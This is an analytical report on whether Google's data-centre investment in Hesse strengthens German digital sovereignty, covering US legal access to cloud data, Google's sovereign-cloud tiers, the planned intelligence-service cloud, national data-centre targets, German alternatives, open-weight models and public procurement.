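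Google says it gives customers freedom of choice and does not lock them in. Its investment could even help customers against Amazon and Microsoft, which are both larger in the cloud market, because any spare capacity in Hesse would give Google a reason to win customers from them with good prices. New customers would benefit most, since they haven't yet built their systems around one provider. But Germany would remain just as dependent on American companies as a group. Many firms could do more to protect themselves. Only 37% consider it essential that they can easily switch providers when they choose a cloud service, and 38% spread their work over several providers.

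### Skills and profits

The third fear is that the best-paid work and most of the profits go elsewhere. Synergy Research Group put the European cloud market at €61 billion in 2024. European providers received about €9 billion of that, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google received about €43 billion. If European providers had kept their 2017 share, they would have earned roughly €8.5 billion more in 2024, although the market might have grown more slowly without the American companies' investment.

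Companies that earn more revenue have more money for research and gain more experience. Engineers learn to run a very large cloud by running one, while a customer's staff mostly learn to use it. Warner wants Europe to become "a creator of critical technologies" rather than simply a "taker". By that standard, a workshop at the AI Center Berlin on building with Gemini falls short, because it makes people better users of Google's technology. Google's development centre in Munich should do more for local skills, because engineers there can work on the technology itself. Some may later start companies, as Jakob Uszkoreit did after he left Google. But Google also competes with German companies for these engineers.

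Antonio Krüger, the head of the AI research centre DFKI, told AFP that it made no sense for Europe to try to overtake the United States and China in the most advanced models. He said European industry has data that can train smaller models for very specific tasks, and that this race is "still wide open". If Krüger is right, Germany could rent the largest models from abroad and still earn a good deal from AI. But a machine builder would need to keep control of its own data and be able to change the model its product uses.

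### Does local investment give Germany bargaining power?

Supporters of foreign investment reply that Germany gains computing capacity it would otherwise lack, know-how from working with Google, and some power to bargain.

The capacity is modest. The first Dietzenbach buildings could draw at most 66 megawatts, just over 1% of the roughly 5 gigawatts that German data centres will reach by 2030, according to a Bitkom forecast cited by Kaufmann. Kaufmann also reports, citing Bloomberg, that Google's German project would have up to 10,000 graphics processors, far fewer than the cost comparison with Google's American sites suggests. The article may have confused it with a project of that size that Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia had announced the week before.

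Google will also decide who uses the computing capacity and on what terms. German firms can rent it, which helps them now, but they can't count on it in a dispute with Washington. What visitors can learn in Berlin is useful too, though most of it concerns Google's own products.

AI Frontiers makes the best case for Europe's bargaining power. AI companies are short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. If such companies come to need European data centres and revenue, a cut-off will hurt them too, giving them a strong reason to lobby against it. AI Frontiers points out that Nvidia was allowed to sell chips to China because the Chinese market mattered to the company.

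The events of June only partly support this argument. The US government issued the order even though Anthropic's revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. It then had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. Commercial ties may therefore shorten a cut-off more reliably than they prevent one.

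Germany's leverage over Google is also limited. American cloud providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, according to Synergy Research Group, whereas Google's German programme averages about €340 million a quarter. Google could manage without two sites in Hesse much more easily than its German customers could manage without its services. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, believes that investment on this scale makes it impossible for European companies to challenge the leaders. If he is right, Google's investment also makes it harder to build alternatives, even though it is supposed to strengthen Germany's position.

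In its submission of September 2025, Google asked for cheaper electricity and a replacement for the discount on grid charges. The German government could ask for something in return, such as computing time for universities or contracts that make it easier to stop using Google's services. It doesn't appear to have announced any such conditions.

Companies are unlikely to pay for an alternative on their own. Although 91% prefer a German cloud provider, only 12% would pay 10% to 20% more for a cloud that keeps their data in Germany and out of foreign reach. They would rather the state went first, and 90% want public bodies to use more European or sovereign cloud services.

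## Can data in Google's German data centres be kept out of US reach?

US authorities can order Google to hand over data it controls, including data on its servers in Hanau. Customers can limit what Google can hand over by encrypting their data and keeping the keys themselves. Google also offers two services that are more isolated and give it little or no access to the data, but customers still need updates from Google.

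At Google's press conference in November 2025, Hesse's digital minister, Kristina Sinemus, said contracts could restrict the use of data to Germany and Europe, heise online reported. A customer could sue Google for breaking such a contract, but the contract doesn't release Google from American law.

### What US authorities can demand

Legal scholars at the Universität zu Köln examined the law for Germany's interior ministry, apparently in early 2025. Their opinion became public only through a freedom of information request, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*.

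Two American laws matter most. One is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which is for criminal investigations. The Swiss federal administration's *Bericht zum US Cloud Act* describes its purpose as access to data in cases of serious crime. The act requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad.

American courts interpret control broadly. Some ask whether a company can get the data in practice, and others whether it has a legal right to it. In 1959 an appeals court held that a company controls a branch's records if one of its officers could have them sent to head office for any business purpose. By that test, Google controls what customers store in Hanau, unless Google can't read the data. Storing the data through a German subsidiary wouldn't change this, because the American parent can tell the subsidiary what to do.

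Congress passed the CLOUD Act during a dispute over whether a US warrant could cover data stored abroad. The FBI had a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal because the older law didn't clearly apply abroad. The act settled the question before the Supreme Court could rule.

US investigators need a warrant to obtain recent messages, and the judge who issues it must see good reason to suspect a crime. Looser conditions apply to older messages and files in the cloud. The FBI can also demand customer and billing data, but not the content of messages, without asking a judge. It sent 11,158 of these demands, called national security letters, in 2023.

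The other law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, is for intelligence. According to the Universität zu Köln, it works like this:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence decide which categories of information the agencies may collect, for up to a year.
2. A special court reviews the categories and the rules in secret. It hears only the government's side and does not examine individual targets.
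3. The government orders providers to hand over data about people who are not American and are outside the United States. It needs no further warrant.
4. A provider can challenge an order in the same court. If it loses and still refuses, it commits a criminal offence.

The information can concern terrorism, weapons or anything related to the conduct of American foreign affairs, so a German ministry's notes on a trade dispute could qualify.

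In 2022 the operator of a cloud data centre successfully argued that section 702 did not cover it. Congress extended the law to such operators in 2024, using a definition so broad that critics think it includes launderettes and hairdressers. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it, as it had done three times before. The CLOUD Act has no expiry date.

Whether section 702 applies to servers outside the United States also depends on whether an American company controls them. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the American law professor Stephen Vladeck wrote in an earlier opinion for Germany's data protection authorities that section 702 may not apply at all if only non-Americans store the data and they do so outside the United States.

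A European provider therefore has a legal advantage, but that doesn't make its customers safe from espionage. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, lets American agencies collect data abroad without a provider's help. The National Security Agency has confirmed that it exploits weaknesses in telecommunications networks to do this. Whoever owns the servers, only good security protects against such collection.

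### The conflict with European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order alone isn't sufficient reason to send personal data abroad. The order must normally be based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Google could therefore face an American order that it can't obey without breaking European law.

The CLOUD Act lets providers object in such cases, but only if the other country has a special agreement with the United States. When the Cologne scholars wrote, Britain and Australia had one, but Germany and the EU did not. Without an agreement, an American court can still weigh the two countries' interests. In 1968 an American court ordered a bank to produce records held in Germany because the bank risked only civil claims there, not a criminal penalty. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a court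 might weigh the conflict differently today. Section 702 has no comparable right to object, and according to the summary of Vladeck's opinion, the GDPR is not a defence.

In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

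The Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 agreement between the EU and the United States on data transfers, doesn't solve this problem. It allows companies to send personal data to certified American firms on the basis that the United States protects it well enough. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, and the Cologne scholars think the 2024 changes to American surveillance law raise new doubts. In September 2025 a lower EU court rejected a challenge to the framework by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed to the Court of Justice. If that court strikes down the framework, companies will find it harder to send data to the United States, but American authorities will keep their powers over data that stays in Hesse.

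### Three grades of separation

Google Cloud's Marianne Janik said at the press conference that customers could choose "how much digital sovereignty they want" from three options. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* page lists them as Data Boundary, Dedicated and Distributed Cloud. One version of Distributed Cloud, which Google used to call Google Cloud Air-Gapped, has no outside connection.

**Data Boundary** adds restrictions to Google's ordinary cloud. Customers can keep their data in a chosen region, restrict Google staff's access by location, and see a log of administrators' actions. They can also keep their encryption keys outside Google. Local partners can manage keys and check Google's work. Verdict names T-Systems and the Schwarz Group as Google's partners in Germany. But Google still runs the machines, so the service stops if Google withdraws it.

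Google Cloud Dedicated is a separate copy of Google's cloud on its own hardware. In Germany, a new company with local staff will run it. Thales, a French defence and technology group, will fully own and control the company. According to Reuters, the German service will use the same technology and operating model as S3NS, Thales's cloud service in France. The French cybersecurity agency has approved the S3NS service, but that approval doesn't cover the German one. Thales says it designed the German service to meet C3A, a new set of criteria from Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI.

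Google Cloud says it separates itself from the service by having the local operator control logins and the most important keys. The operator also builds the software from Google's source code instead of installing finished programs. All traffic between Google and the separate cloud passes through a checkpoint, where the operator can review and reject it. "Standard" Google staff have no direct access, which leaves open whether other staff could get it in special cases. If the link to Google breaks, the service should keep running for up to 12 months.

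The service is still a preview in Germany, and Thales hopes to open it fully by the end of 2026. *Google hands over Sovereign Cloud to Thales* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Thales is also due to take control of the keys by then, so early customers may not have that protection yet. It isn't clear whether the hardware will be in Hanau, Dietzenbach or somewhere else.

An American court would find it much harder to reach this service, but perhaps not impossible. Courts look at how much business a foreign company does in the United States. The Cologne scholars cite the case of Scrutinizer, a German software firm that won 156 American customers through its English website. Because of those customers, an American appeals court allowed a rival to sue the firm in the United States. Thales's new company will serve the German market, so it should have a stronger defence. But Thales itself does business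 in the United States, which gives the American government another way to apply pressure.

**Google Distributed Cloud** runs Google's software on the customer's premises. The connected version keeps its link to Google, while the air-gapped version has no connection to Google or the internet. Google says it can neither access the air-gapped system remotely nor shut it down. ITPro's *Google is getting serious on cloud sovereignty* reports that Google, a partner or the customer can run this version. The choice of operator matters legally because Google could instruct its own employees on the site to hand over data.

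ITPro also reports that the US government has cleared the air-gapped version for top-secret material. The clearance is good evidence that this version protects data against outside attackers. It is much weaker evidence that German data would be safe from US orders to Google, because the US government doesn't need to protect its own data from those orders.

### The German armed forces and the intelligence cloud

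BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, has partnered with Google since 2025. When Janik cited the partnership as an example, heise online called it "highly controversial". The dispute grew on 26 October 2026, when the broadcasters NDR and WDR reported a plan to build a shared cloud for Germany's intelligence services on Google's air-gapped system.

Frischholz's *Gemeinsame Geheimdienst-Cloud* summarises their report. Germany's federal services for foreign, domestic and military intelligence want to exchange documents classified up to "secret". Sharing them is slow now, and staff can read some only on special computers in particular offices. The new system would run in a data centre at BWI and cost at least €500 million. The services had planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, but it will be late because the BSI is still examining several components.

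Sven Herpig, a security expert at the think tank Interface, expects an approved system to store and process data properly. He is more concerned about updates, which will still come from Google. He asked whether the operator in Germany could judge what an update might do, and how large a change would require the BSI to approve the system again.

If BWI installs an update, a hidden flaw could get into the system, although stolen data would still need a way out. Delaying the update leaves known weaknesses open. An air gap makes such weaknesses harder to exploit, but an employee or an infected USB stick could still get past it.

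The domestic intelligence service rejected the criticism, but accounts of its reply differ. Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman istihbarat kurumları gizli veri alışverişi için Google bulut sistemi kurmayı planlıyor* reports that the service called the concerns about an American supplier unfounded. EconoTimes' *Germany's Intelligence Agencies Plan Google Cloud for Classified Files* reports that it still gives priority to European options but says it needs modern platforms. The service may have said both, but neither statement answers Herpig's questions.

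Chancellor Friedrich Merz defended the plan on 2 November. According to *Vertrauen ist kein Update* (2026), a post on a private blog that draws on press reports, Merz said he had great confidence in the services and pointed out that Google was investing in Germany and Europe. The investment is a weak argument here because the intelligence cloud would run at BWI, so Google's buildings in Hesse would not make it safer or less dependent on updates.

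The same post cites heise for the estimate that the services would have to move to another system within months if the updates stopped. The system wouldn't switch off, but the longer it went without security fixes, the harder it would be to justify using it for secret documents.

The United States could stop the updates even if Google wanted to keep supplying them. American companies must obey sanctions and export controls, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two AI models in June 2026. According to the post, Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denies suspending its services to the court.

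### A hospital asks Gemini to summarise patient records

Two German university hospitals, in Freiburg and Schleswig-Holstein, use Google Cloud. Jens Scholz, chief executive of the Schleswig-Holstein hospital, said the hospital retained "full sovereignty over its data". A hypothetical hospital illustrates what such a promise can cover. It keeps a million patient files in Hanau under Data Boundary, holds its own encryption keys and uses Gemini to summarise 200 files a day.

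Files **at rest** are in storage and not in use. The cloud encrypts each file with a separate key and then encrypts that key with a master key, which the hospital keeps on a device outside Google. To open a file, Google's system sends the encrypted file key to the hospital's device, which decrypts it and sends it back. The hospital can set rules for these requests or refuse them all.

If an American court demands the archive, Google can hand over only unreadable data. The Cologne scholars think the CLOUD Act would probably not apply to data that the provider can't decrypt, because the provider doesn't control it. But they warn that American courts can punish companies for failing to preserve evidence, so a provider that makes itself unable to decrypt data takes a risk. In theory, American authorities could also seize the servers and try to break the encryption, but they would need German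 help if the servers were in Hesse.

**In transit** between the hospital and Hanau, an encrypted connection protects the files. Anyone tapping the cable would see when the hospital sends data and how much, but not what is in it. This protection ends at Google's servers, which decrypt the connection.

Customer-held keys don't protect data while it is **in use**. Gemini turns pieces of text into numbers and calculates how they relate to one another. It can't do this with encrypted text, because encryption is meant to destroy every visible pattern. Methods for calculating with encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large language model. The hospital's device therefore has to release the key, and the patient's file is readable in the computer's memory while Gemini writes the summary.

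At 200 summaries a day, up to 73,000 files a year, or about 7% of the archive, would pass through memory in readable form. The hospital's keys protect the rest as long as no other program opens it. The hospital could remove names and addresses first, though a rare disease and a date of birth may still identify someone. It should also check whether Google stores the text or the summary afterwards, because a readable copy would undo much of the protection.

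### Encrypted memory

Confidential computing can narrow the gap. The processor encrypts the data in the computer's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data. For the hospital, it would work in four steps:

1. The computer starts a protected area and loads the software into it.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key built into the chip.
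3. The hospital's key device compares the fingerprint with the version it has approved. If they match, it releases the key for the file.
4. The software decrypts the file inside the protected area, and Gemini writes the summary there.

If someone ordered Google to add a program that copied patient records, the fingerprint would change and the hospital's device could withhold the key. This makes secret access harder, but only if every chip that handles the text has the protection, including the AI chips, which do most of the calculations.

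The hospital still has to trust Google, because it can check that the software hasn't changed but can hardly check what Google's software does. It must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American. In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven and in Britain broke the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost about $50. They needed physical access to the computer, which a data centre's operator has. Confidential computing also can't stop anyone from shutting down the service.

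With Dedicated, Thales's German company would run the computers that hold the readable text, so German staff and courts would have more control. But the hospital might not get Gemini. Google Cloud explicitly offers it on Distributed Cloud, while its description of Dedicated mentions large language models without naming Gemini. Chizhik takes Bosch's purchase of 120,000 Gemini licences as a sign that companies can combine sovereignty with leading AI. But the article doesn't report that Bosch will use the licences on Thales's platform, so the purchase is weak evidence that companies can combine the two.

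The air-gapped version would let the hospital run Gemini in its own building, with no connection through which records could reach Google. The hospital would need suitable hardware and specialist staff, and would have to install each new version of Gemini itself, which few hospitals could justify just to summarise files.

The table compares the three grades, assuming that customers hold their own keys with Data Boundary and that Google doesn't operate the air-gapped system.

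| Threat | Data Boundary | Dedicated | Distributed Cloud, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret access | Stored data is unreadable without the customer's key. Data in use is exposed, but less so with confidential computing. | Ordinary Google staff have no direct access. Hacking or a tampered update could still work. | Nobody can get in over the internet. An insider or a tampered update could still cause harm. |
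| Court order to Google | Google can hand over whatever it can read. | Google probably has no control over the data. Pressure on Thales is possible. | Google has no data to hand over. |
| Shutdown | The service stops. | The service should run for up to 12 months. | Google can't switch it off remotely. |
| End of updates | The customer has to leave, because Google maintains the whole service. | The customer has up to 12 months to move. | The system keeps running but becomes less secure, and the customer may have to move within months. |

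## What is Germany building that does not depend on Google?

The most prominent German projects are a data centre that the Schwarz Group is building at Lübbenau in Brandenburg and an AI cloud that Deutsche Telekom runs in Munich. Customers can use both without storing their data with an American cloud company, but both rely on chips from outside Europe for AI. The federal government also wants far more computing capacity by 2030, though Google's data centres count towards its target just as German ones do.

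### The targets for 2030

On 18 March 2026, less than two weeks after the AI centre opened, the federal cabinet adopted a national strategy for data centres. The Bundesregierung's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026) aims to at least double Germany's data centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, and to at least quadruple the part used for AI and high-performance computing. That means raising the total power for computers from 2,980 megawatts to about 6,000, and the part for AI and high-performance computing from just under 500 megawatts to about 2,000.

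The AI target is less ambitious than it sounds, because the Borderstep Institute, which supplied the baseline, already expected Germany to reach about 2,000 megawatts for AI and high-performance computing by 2030. The overall target goes well beyond the institute's forecast of 5,000 megawatts in total.

The figures also depend on what counts as AI capacity. The consultancy Deloitte includes every data centre that could in principle run AI, and arrives at 1,600 megawatts for 2025. Four times that would be 6,400 megawatts, more than the government's target for all data centres combined.

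Growth in the first year was close to the pace required. According to figures from the industry association Bitkom, reported by BÖRSE ONLINE in November 2026, AI and high-performance computing accounted for 670 megawatts, or about 20% of all capacity, which implies a total of roughly 3,350 megawatts. AI capacity has grown by about a third in a year, slightly more than the 32% a year required. Total capacity has grown by about 12%, compared with the required 15% or so.

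Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) puts companies' investment in German data centres at €23.5 billion for 2026, up 57% on the year before. Google's programme, averaging €1.4 billion a year, would be about 6% of that. But Germany started far behind the United States. In its comments on the strategy, Bitkom notes that the US had about 48,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, and that its ten largest data centres together match all of Germany's roughly 2,000.

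Megawatts are also an imperfect measure of computing. If an operator replaces old servers with new ones that do three times as much work on the same electricity, its computing capacity triples but its connected load stays the same. Asked about this in parliament, the government replied that connected load was the international standard and allowed the best comparison (Bundesregierung, *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität*, 2026). The government plans to check progress towards the targets for the first time at the end of the current parliament.

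The bigger weakness for digital sovereignty is that the targets don't cover who owns the data centres. The government could reach 6,000 megawatts mainly with American data centres and leave German companies as dependent as before. It says it welcomes investment from outside Europe but mainly wants to strengthen German and European companies. However, it has set no target for their share, and it told parliament that it has no complete list of data centres planned or under construction.

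### Grid connections, prices and protest

The strategy is a non-binding policy framework, as Morgan Lewis explains in *German Government Adopts National Data Center Strategy* (2026). Most of its measures are promises to propose new rules within a year, and any that cost money must still be included in the budget. Bitkom found the strategy too vague in many places.

The most urgent problem is the electricity grid. About 80% of the operators and experts in Borderstep's latest study called limited grid connections the biggest challenge. Data centres compete for connections with factories, large heat pumps and above all batteries. Battery developers alone have asked the four companies that run Germany's long-distance grid for connections totalling hundreds of gigawatts, many times the capacity of all the country's data centres.

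Many of these projects may never be built, but their requests can still hold up others. In its September 2025 submission, Google blamed the "first come, first served" rule and asked grid companies to favour projects that have land and financing. The government has since promised a similar change for local grids, where a reservation would depend on how far a project has progressed. It also wants standard contracts for flexible connections, under which a data centre starts with less power than it will eventually need or accepts limits at busy times.

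According to Kuhn and Vargas, the American company EdgeConneX planned to run a data centre in Maintal, near Frankfurt, on its own gas power station until it could get a grid connection, possibly in 2037. Residents protested, and the company has put the project on hold.

Electricity is also expensive. The government says German prices are in the upper third internationally and wants the European Commission to let data centres receive compensation for part of their carbon costs. On the day the cabinet adopted the strategy, the internet industry association eco welcomed the targets but said electricity prices and investment conditions remained unresolved. In November, Bitkom was still calling for a lower electricity tax or a reduced industrial price. Google wants the same, and cheaper electricity would help both German and American operators.

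Permits are the third obstacle. Companies complain that procedures are slow and differ from place to place. The government plans to review the procedures with operators, look for steps that can be sped up and identify suitable land in advance, such as the sites of former power stations and mines.

Local residents can stop a project too. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Tyskland planerar att bygga dubbelt så många datacenter* that the council in Groß-Gerau, south-west of Frankfurt, rejected a €2.5 billion data centre in 2026 after protests. However, in a survey for Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026), 66% of respondents were positive about a new data centre where they lived, though 88% thought data centres used too much energy. People who support a data centre in a survey may still object to one 40 metres from their home.

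Towns often gain little from hosting data centres. Germany divides a company's local business tax between its sites according to the wages it pays at each. If a company pays €100 million in wages and only €5 million of that at its data centre, the town with the data centre can tax 5% of the company's German profit. Dietzenbach expects about 100 skilled jobs from Google's site. The cabinet has adopted a reform that should give such towns a larger share, but a town will still get little if a company records its profits in another country.

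The government is also loosening environmental rules. A bill that the cabinet approved in June 2026 would give data centres more time to switch to renewable electricity and relax the duty to reuse heat. It would also let operators withhold business secrets from the energy data they publish. The government points out that the bill sets a stricter limit on the electricity used for cooling and other overheads. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) accuses the government of giving in to large technology companies. The government hopes the new rules will take effect in January 2027. If they do, residents could find it harder to check the plans of any operator, German or American.

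### The main projects compared

The table compares the German projects with those of the three American hyperscalers. "Over 100 MW" means that Kuhn and Vargas list the project among sites with a connected load above 100 MW.

| Owner and place | Connected load | Cost | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Digits, Lübbenau (Brandenburg) | Over 100 MW | Probably €11 billion | From outside Europe | Due to open at the end of 2027 |
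| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | Perhaps 15–20 MW (estimate) | €1 billion, with Nvidia | Nvidia, up to 10,000 | Running since early 2026 |
| German bid for an EU AI gigafactory | Undecided | Undecided | Government wants some European designs | EU call for bids still in preparation in July 2026 |
| Amazon, three sites in Hesse and two in Brandenburg | Over 100 MW each | No total for these sites | Amazon's own and Nvidia's | Planned or under construction |
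| Microsoft, three sites west of Cologne | Over 100 MW each | No total for these sites | Mainly Nvidia | Planned or under construction |
| Google, Dietzenbach (Hesse) | Over 100 MW, about 66 MW in the first buildings | Most of €5.5 billion, according to Baxtel | Google's own and Nvidia's | First part due in 2027 |

The chips listed for the American companies are those they use worldwide, as the mix at each German site isn't public.

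**Lübbenau** is the largest German-owned project here by cost. In a speech published by the Bundesregierung, the digital ministry told parliament that one large German company was investing €11 billion in data centres in Brandenburg. It didn't name the company, but the description fits Schwarz. That is twice Google's budget for all of Germany. At the cost per megawatt of Google's American sites, it would buy about 340 megawatts, so Lübbenau could eventually be much larger than the first buildings in Dietzenbach. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Boom lässt Strombedarf von Rechenzentren stark steigen* (2026) gives the opening date as the end of 2027.

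**The Munich cloud** is far smaller but already exists. Deutsche Telekom says that it and its partner Polarise converted an existing data centre and planned to fill it with more than 1,000 of Nvidia's DGX B200 systems and other Nvidia servers. Each DGX B200 contains eight AI chips and can draw about 14 kilowatts, the basis for the estimate in the table. Fierce Network's *DT and Nvidia build sovereign Industrial AI Cloud* puts the partnership at €1 billion. With 10,000 chips, the site would have roughly a tenth of the AI computing power that Google's €5.5 billion could buy.

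**The gigafactory** is still only a plan. The EU wants to support up to five of these very large AI data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Germany wants at least one of them, led by a private German operator. In March the government expected the winners to be chosen in the summer, but at the end of July it said the call for bids was still in preparation.

The word "gigafactory" has also caused confusion. According to heise online's *Germany wants to lead in AI*, Nvidia promised in 2025 to build at least one gigafactory in Germany, with Deutsche Telekom as partner for the first project. That project became the Munich cloud, which has about a tenth of the chips the EU expects in a gigafactory.

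If a German bid wins, the federal government will guarantee to buy computing time, giving the operator a reliable customer before it attracts private ones. The government otherwise spends little on private data centres. It has no subsidy programme for them, and a European project for smaller, distributed sites was to receive at most €5 million in 2026 and €80 million in the draft budget for 2027. Schwarz is investing more than a hundred times as much in Brandenburg.

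### Which kinds of reliance would they reduce?

German companies rely on the United States for chips, cloud services, AI models and everyday software, and the German projects mainly reduce that reliance for cloud services. A customer who moves from Google to Schwarz's data centre gets a supplier headquartered in Germany. An American court would find it much harder to obtain the customer's data, and the US government couldn't end the service by ordering Google to stop it.

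The Munich cloud offers the same advantage and also reduces reliance on American business software. Deutsche Telekom (2025) says SAP, the German software company, supplies applications and a platform on which public bodies can build their own. The partners include Siemens, several German robotics firms and Perplexity, an American AI company, so customers of a sovereign cloud may still choose to run an American service on it.

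Neither project ends Germany's reliance on non-European chips. The government admits that the country's existing and planned data centres use AI hardware from outside Europe, and that European chips can hardly compete with the "quasi-monopolies". Germany's most powerful research computer, Jupiter in Jülich, also runs on Nvidia chips.

Relying on a chip supplier is less dangerous day to day than relying on a cloud provider. If the US banned the export of AI chips to Germany, those already in Munich would keep working. Deutsche Telekom couldn't easily expand or replace broken parts, and it might lose updates for Nvidia's software, but its customers would have months or years to adapt, whereas customers whose cloud provider stopped the service might have none.

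The government wants at least some of the gigafactory's chips to come from a European designer, and it is supporting a joint European programme to develop such chips. But Europe lacks competitive processor cores and memory, so the first chips would probably handle only part of the work. A factory outside Europe might also have to make them.

The German companies are not entirely independent of Google. Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems and the Schwarz Group both partner with Google on its sovereign cloud services, so a customer who chooses a German supplier may still be buying Google's cloud.

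### The declaration with Nvidia

On 19 October 2026, Germany's economy and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia, another American supplier, at an investment summit in Berlin, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) reports that they want to develop AI models for robots and industrial plants together. The field is often called "physical AI" because the models control machines as well as producing text or images. Nvidia also outlined investments in four German start-ups.

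The declaration builds on one of Germany's strengths, its manufacturers' data from machines and production lines, which American AI companies can't collect from the internet. Chancellor Friedrich Merz urged companies to make this data available. A model trained on it could detect that a machine is about to fail, or help a factory robot handle an unfamiliar part.

But the partnership does not reduce reliance on Nvidia's chips, and could increase it. Developers who build a model with Nvidia's software usually find it easiest to keep running it on Nvidia's hardware, because moving it to another manufacturer's chips means adapting and testing the software again. The important details for German industry will be who may use the data, who owns the finished models and whether they run well on other chips. The declaration of intent is not a contract, so all three can still be negotiated.

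Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned against handing knowledge and value to other countries, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Bundesregierung und Nvidia wollen KI in der Industrie vorantreiben* (2026). This is good advice, but it also applies to relying on Nvidia. The company says it has invested almost $1 billion in Germany, and it earns money from nearly every company that tries to build an alternative to Google.

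### European models and open-weight models

A German data centre also needs a model to run, and the strongest at the end of 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The French developer Mistral was still behind them at the time of the American cut-off in June, according to Birchall, and it doesn't appear to have caught up since.

For many jobs this gap matters little. A model that sorts invoices or answers questions about a machine's manual doesn't have to be the best. The gap matters more for difficult programming, scientific research and the search for security flaws, where a stronger model may succeed at work that a weaker one can't do. The federal government hopes to narrow the gap with a European research programme that would support a large shared model and the technology to train it. But the programme focuses mainly on AI for particular industries, much as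 Antonio Krüger of the research centre DFKI recommends.

Companies that don't want to wait can use an open-weight model. The weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. If the developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can download the model and run it without contacting the developer. The strongest open-weight models mostly come from China and trail the best American models by months.

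A medium-sized company can afford the hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. One of the DGX B200 systems in Munich has about 1,440 gigabytes, enough for the model and the text it is working on. A smaller model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on a powerful office computer.

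Running an open-weight model in Germany would have protected a company against the cut-off in June. The US government could have ordered a developer to stop offering new downloads, but the company's own copy would have kept working. Running such a model would also solve much of the problem for the hospital that wants to summarise patient records. The text would still be readable in memory while the model processes it, but the computer would belong to the hospital or a German operator instead of Google. The hospital could also train the model further on its own examples, if the model's licence and data protection law allow it.

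There are several drawbacks:

- The company has to pay for the hardware and the specialists who run it, even when nobody is using the model. A small firm with a few hundred requests a day will usually pay less for a cloud service.
- The developer can stop publishing new versions. The old one won't get worse, but competitors may soon have something better.
- Published weights don't show what data the developer used or whether the model has hidden faults. A Chinese model may also avoid or distort subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government.
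- The chips are still American designs in most cases.

A German company that replaces Gemini with a Chinese model on its own computers still uses a foreign developer's model, but that developer can't read the company's data or switch the model off. For most uses, this makes the company more independent. But testing the model for hidden faults is hard, so a ministry would have good reason to prefer a somewhat weaker European model for sensitive work.

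### What public buyers can demand

Public bodies could become the customers that European suppliers lack, but they can't simply refuse to buy from American companies. For larger contracts, EU and German procurement law requires them to invite competition and treat bidders equally. The EU and the United States have also opened many public contracts to each other's companies under a World Trade Organization agreement. Google can also bid through an EU subsidiary, which is legally a European company.

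Buyers have more freedom to decide what the service must do, as long as their requirements relate to the contract and are proportionate. If a ministry needed a cloud for its files, a rule that only European-owned companies may bid would be open to challenge. The ministry could more safely require the service to keep running for 12 months without deliveries from outside the EU, prevent foreign authorities from obtaining readable data, and return all files in a standard format when the contract ends.

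Google's ordinary cloud with extra restrictions would fail such a test, because it would stop working if Google withdrew it. The service Thales is preparing with Google's technology might pass. Such requirements therefore protect the ministry but don't guarantee orders for a European developer.

The law allows exceptions for essential security interests, so public buyers in defence and intelligence have the most freedom to exclude foreign suppliers. Yet the German intelligence services chose Google's air-gapped system for their shared cloud.

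The federal government wants the EU to change the rules through a planned law, the Cloud and AI Development Act. It hopes the act will do three things:

- set common criteria for sovereign cloud services across the EU
- make it easier for public bodies to find and buy European services, for example through a European marketplace
- require or reward a high share of European and local work in the construction and operation of data centres

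These are Germany's wishes from March 2026, when the government expected a proposal from the European Commission that spring. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it becomes law, which usually takes more than a year, so German buyers almost certainly still have to follow the existing rules in December 2026. The Commission has also promised to revise the EU's general procurement law and allow a preference for European products in some strategic areas.

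The German government says federal offices should use approved commercial cloud services that are European "where possible". It is also buying a sovereign cloud platform for AI as part of the *Deutschland-Stack*, a shared set of technology for public bodies. The platform is meant to use open standards and several clouds, which should make it easier to replace a supplier. SAP and Deutsche Telekom have presented their Munich cloud as a basis for the Deutschland-Stack.

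### The dispute over "Buy European"

Before the strategy existed, Google warned in a submission to the digital ministry that an exclusionary "Buy European" policy could hold back innovation and economic growth in Europe. It recommended that Germany strengthen customers' freedom of choice, encourage trusted partnerships and support open competition. Google argued that this would give Germany world-class technology while keeping the country firmly in control of its digital future.

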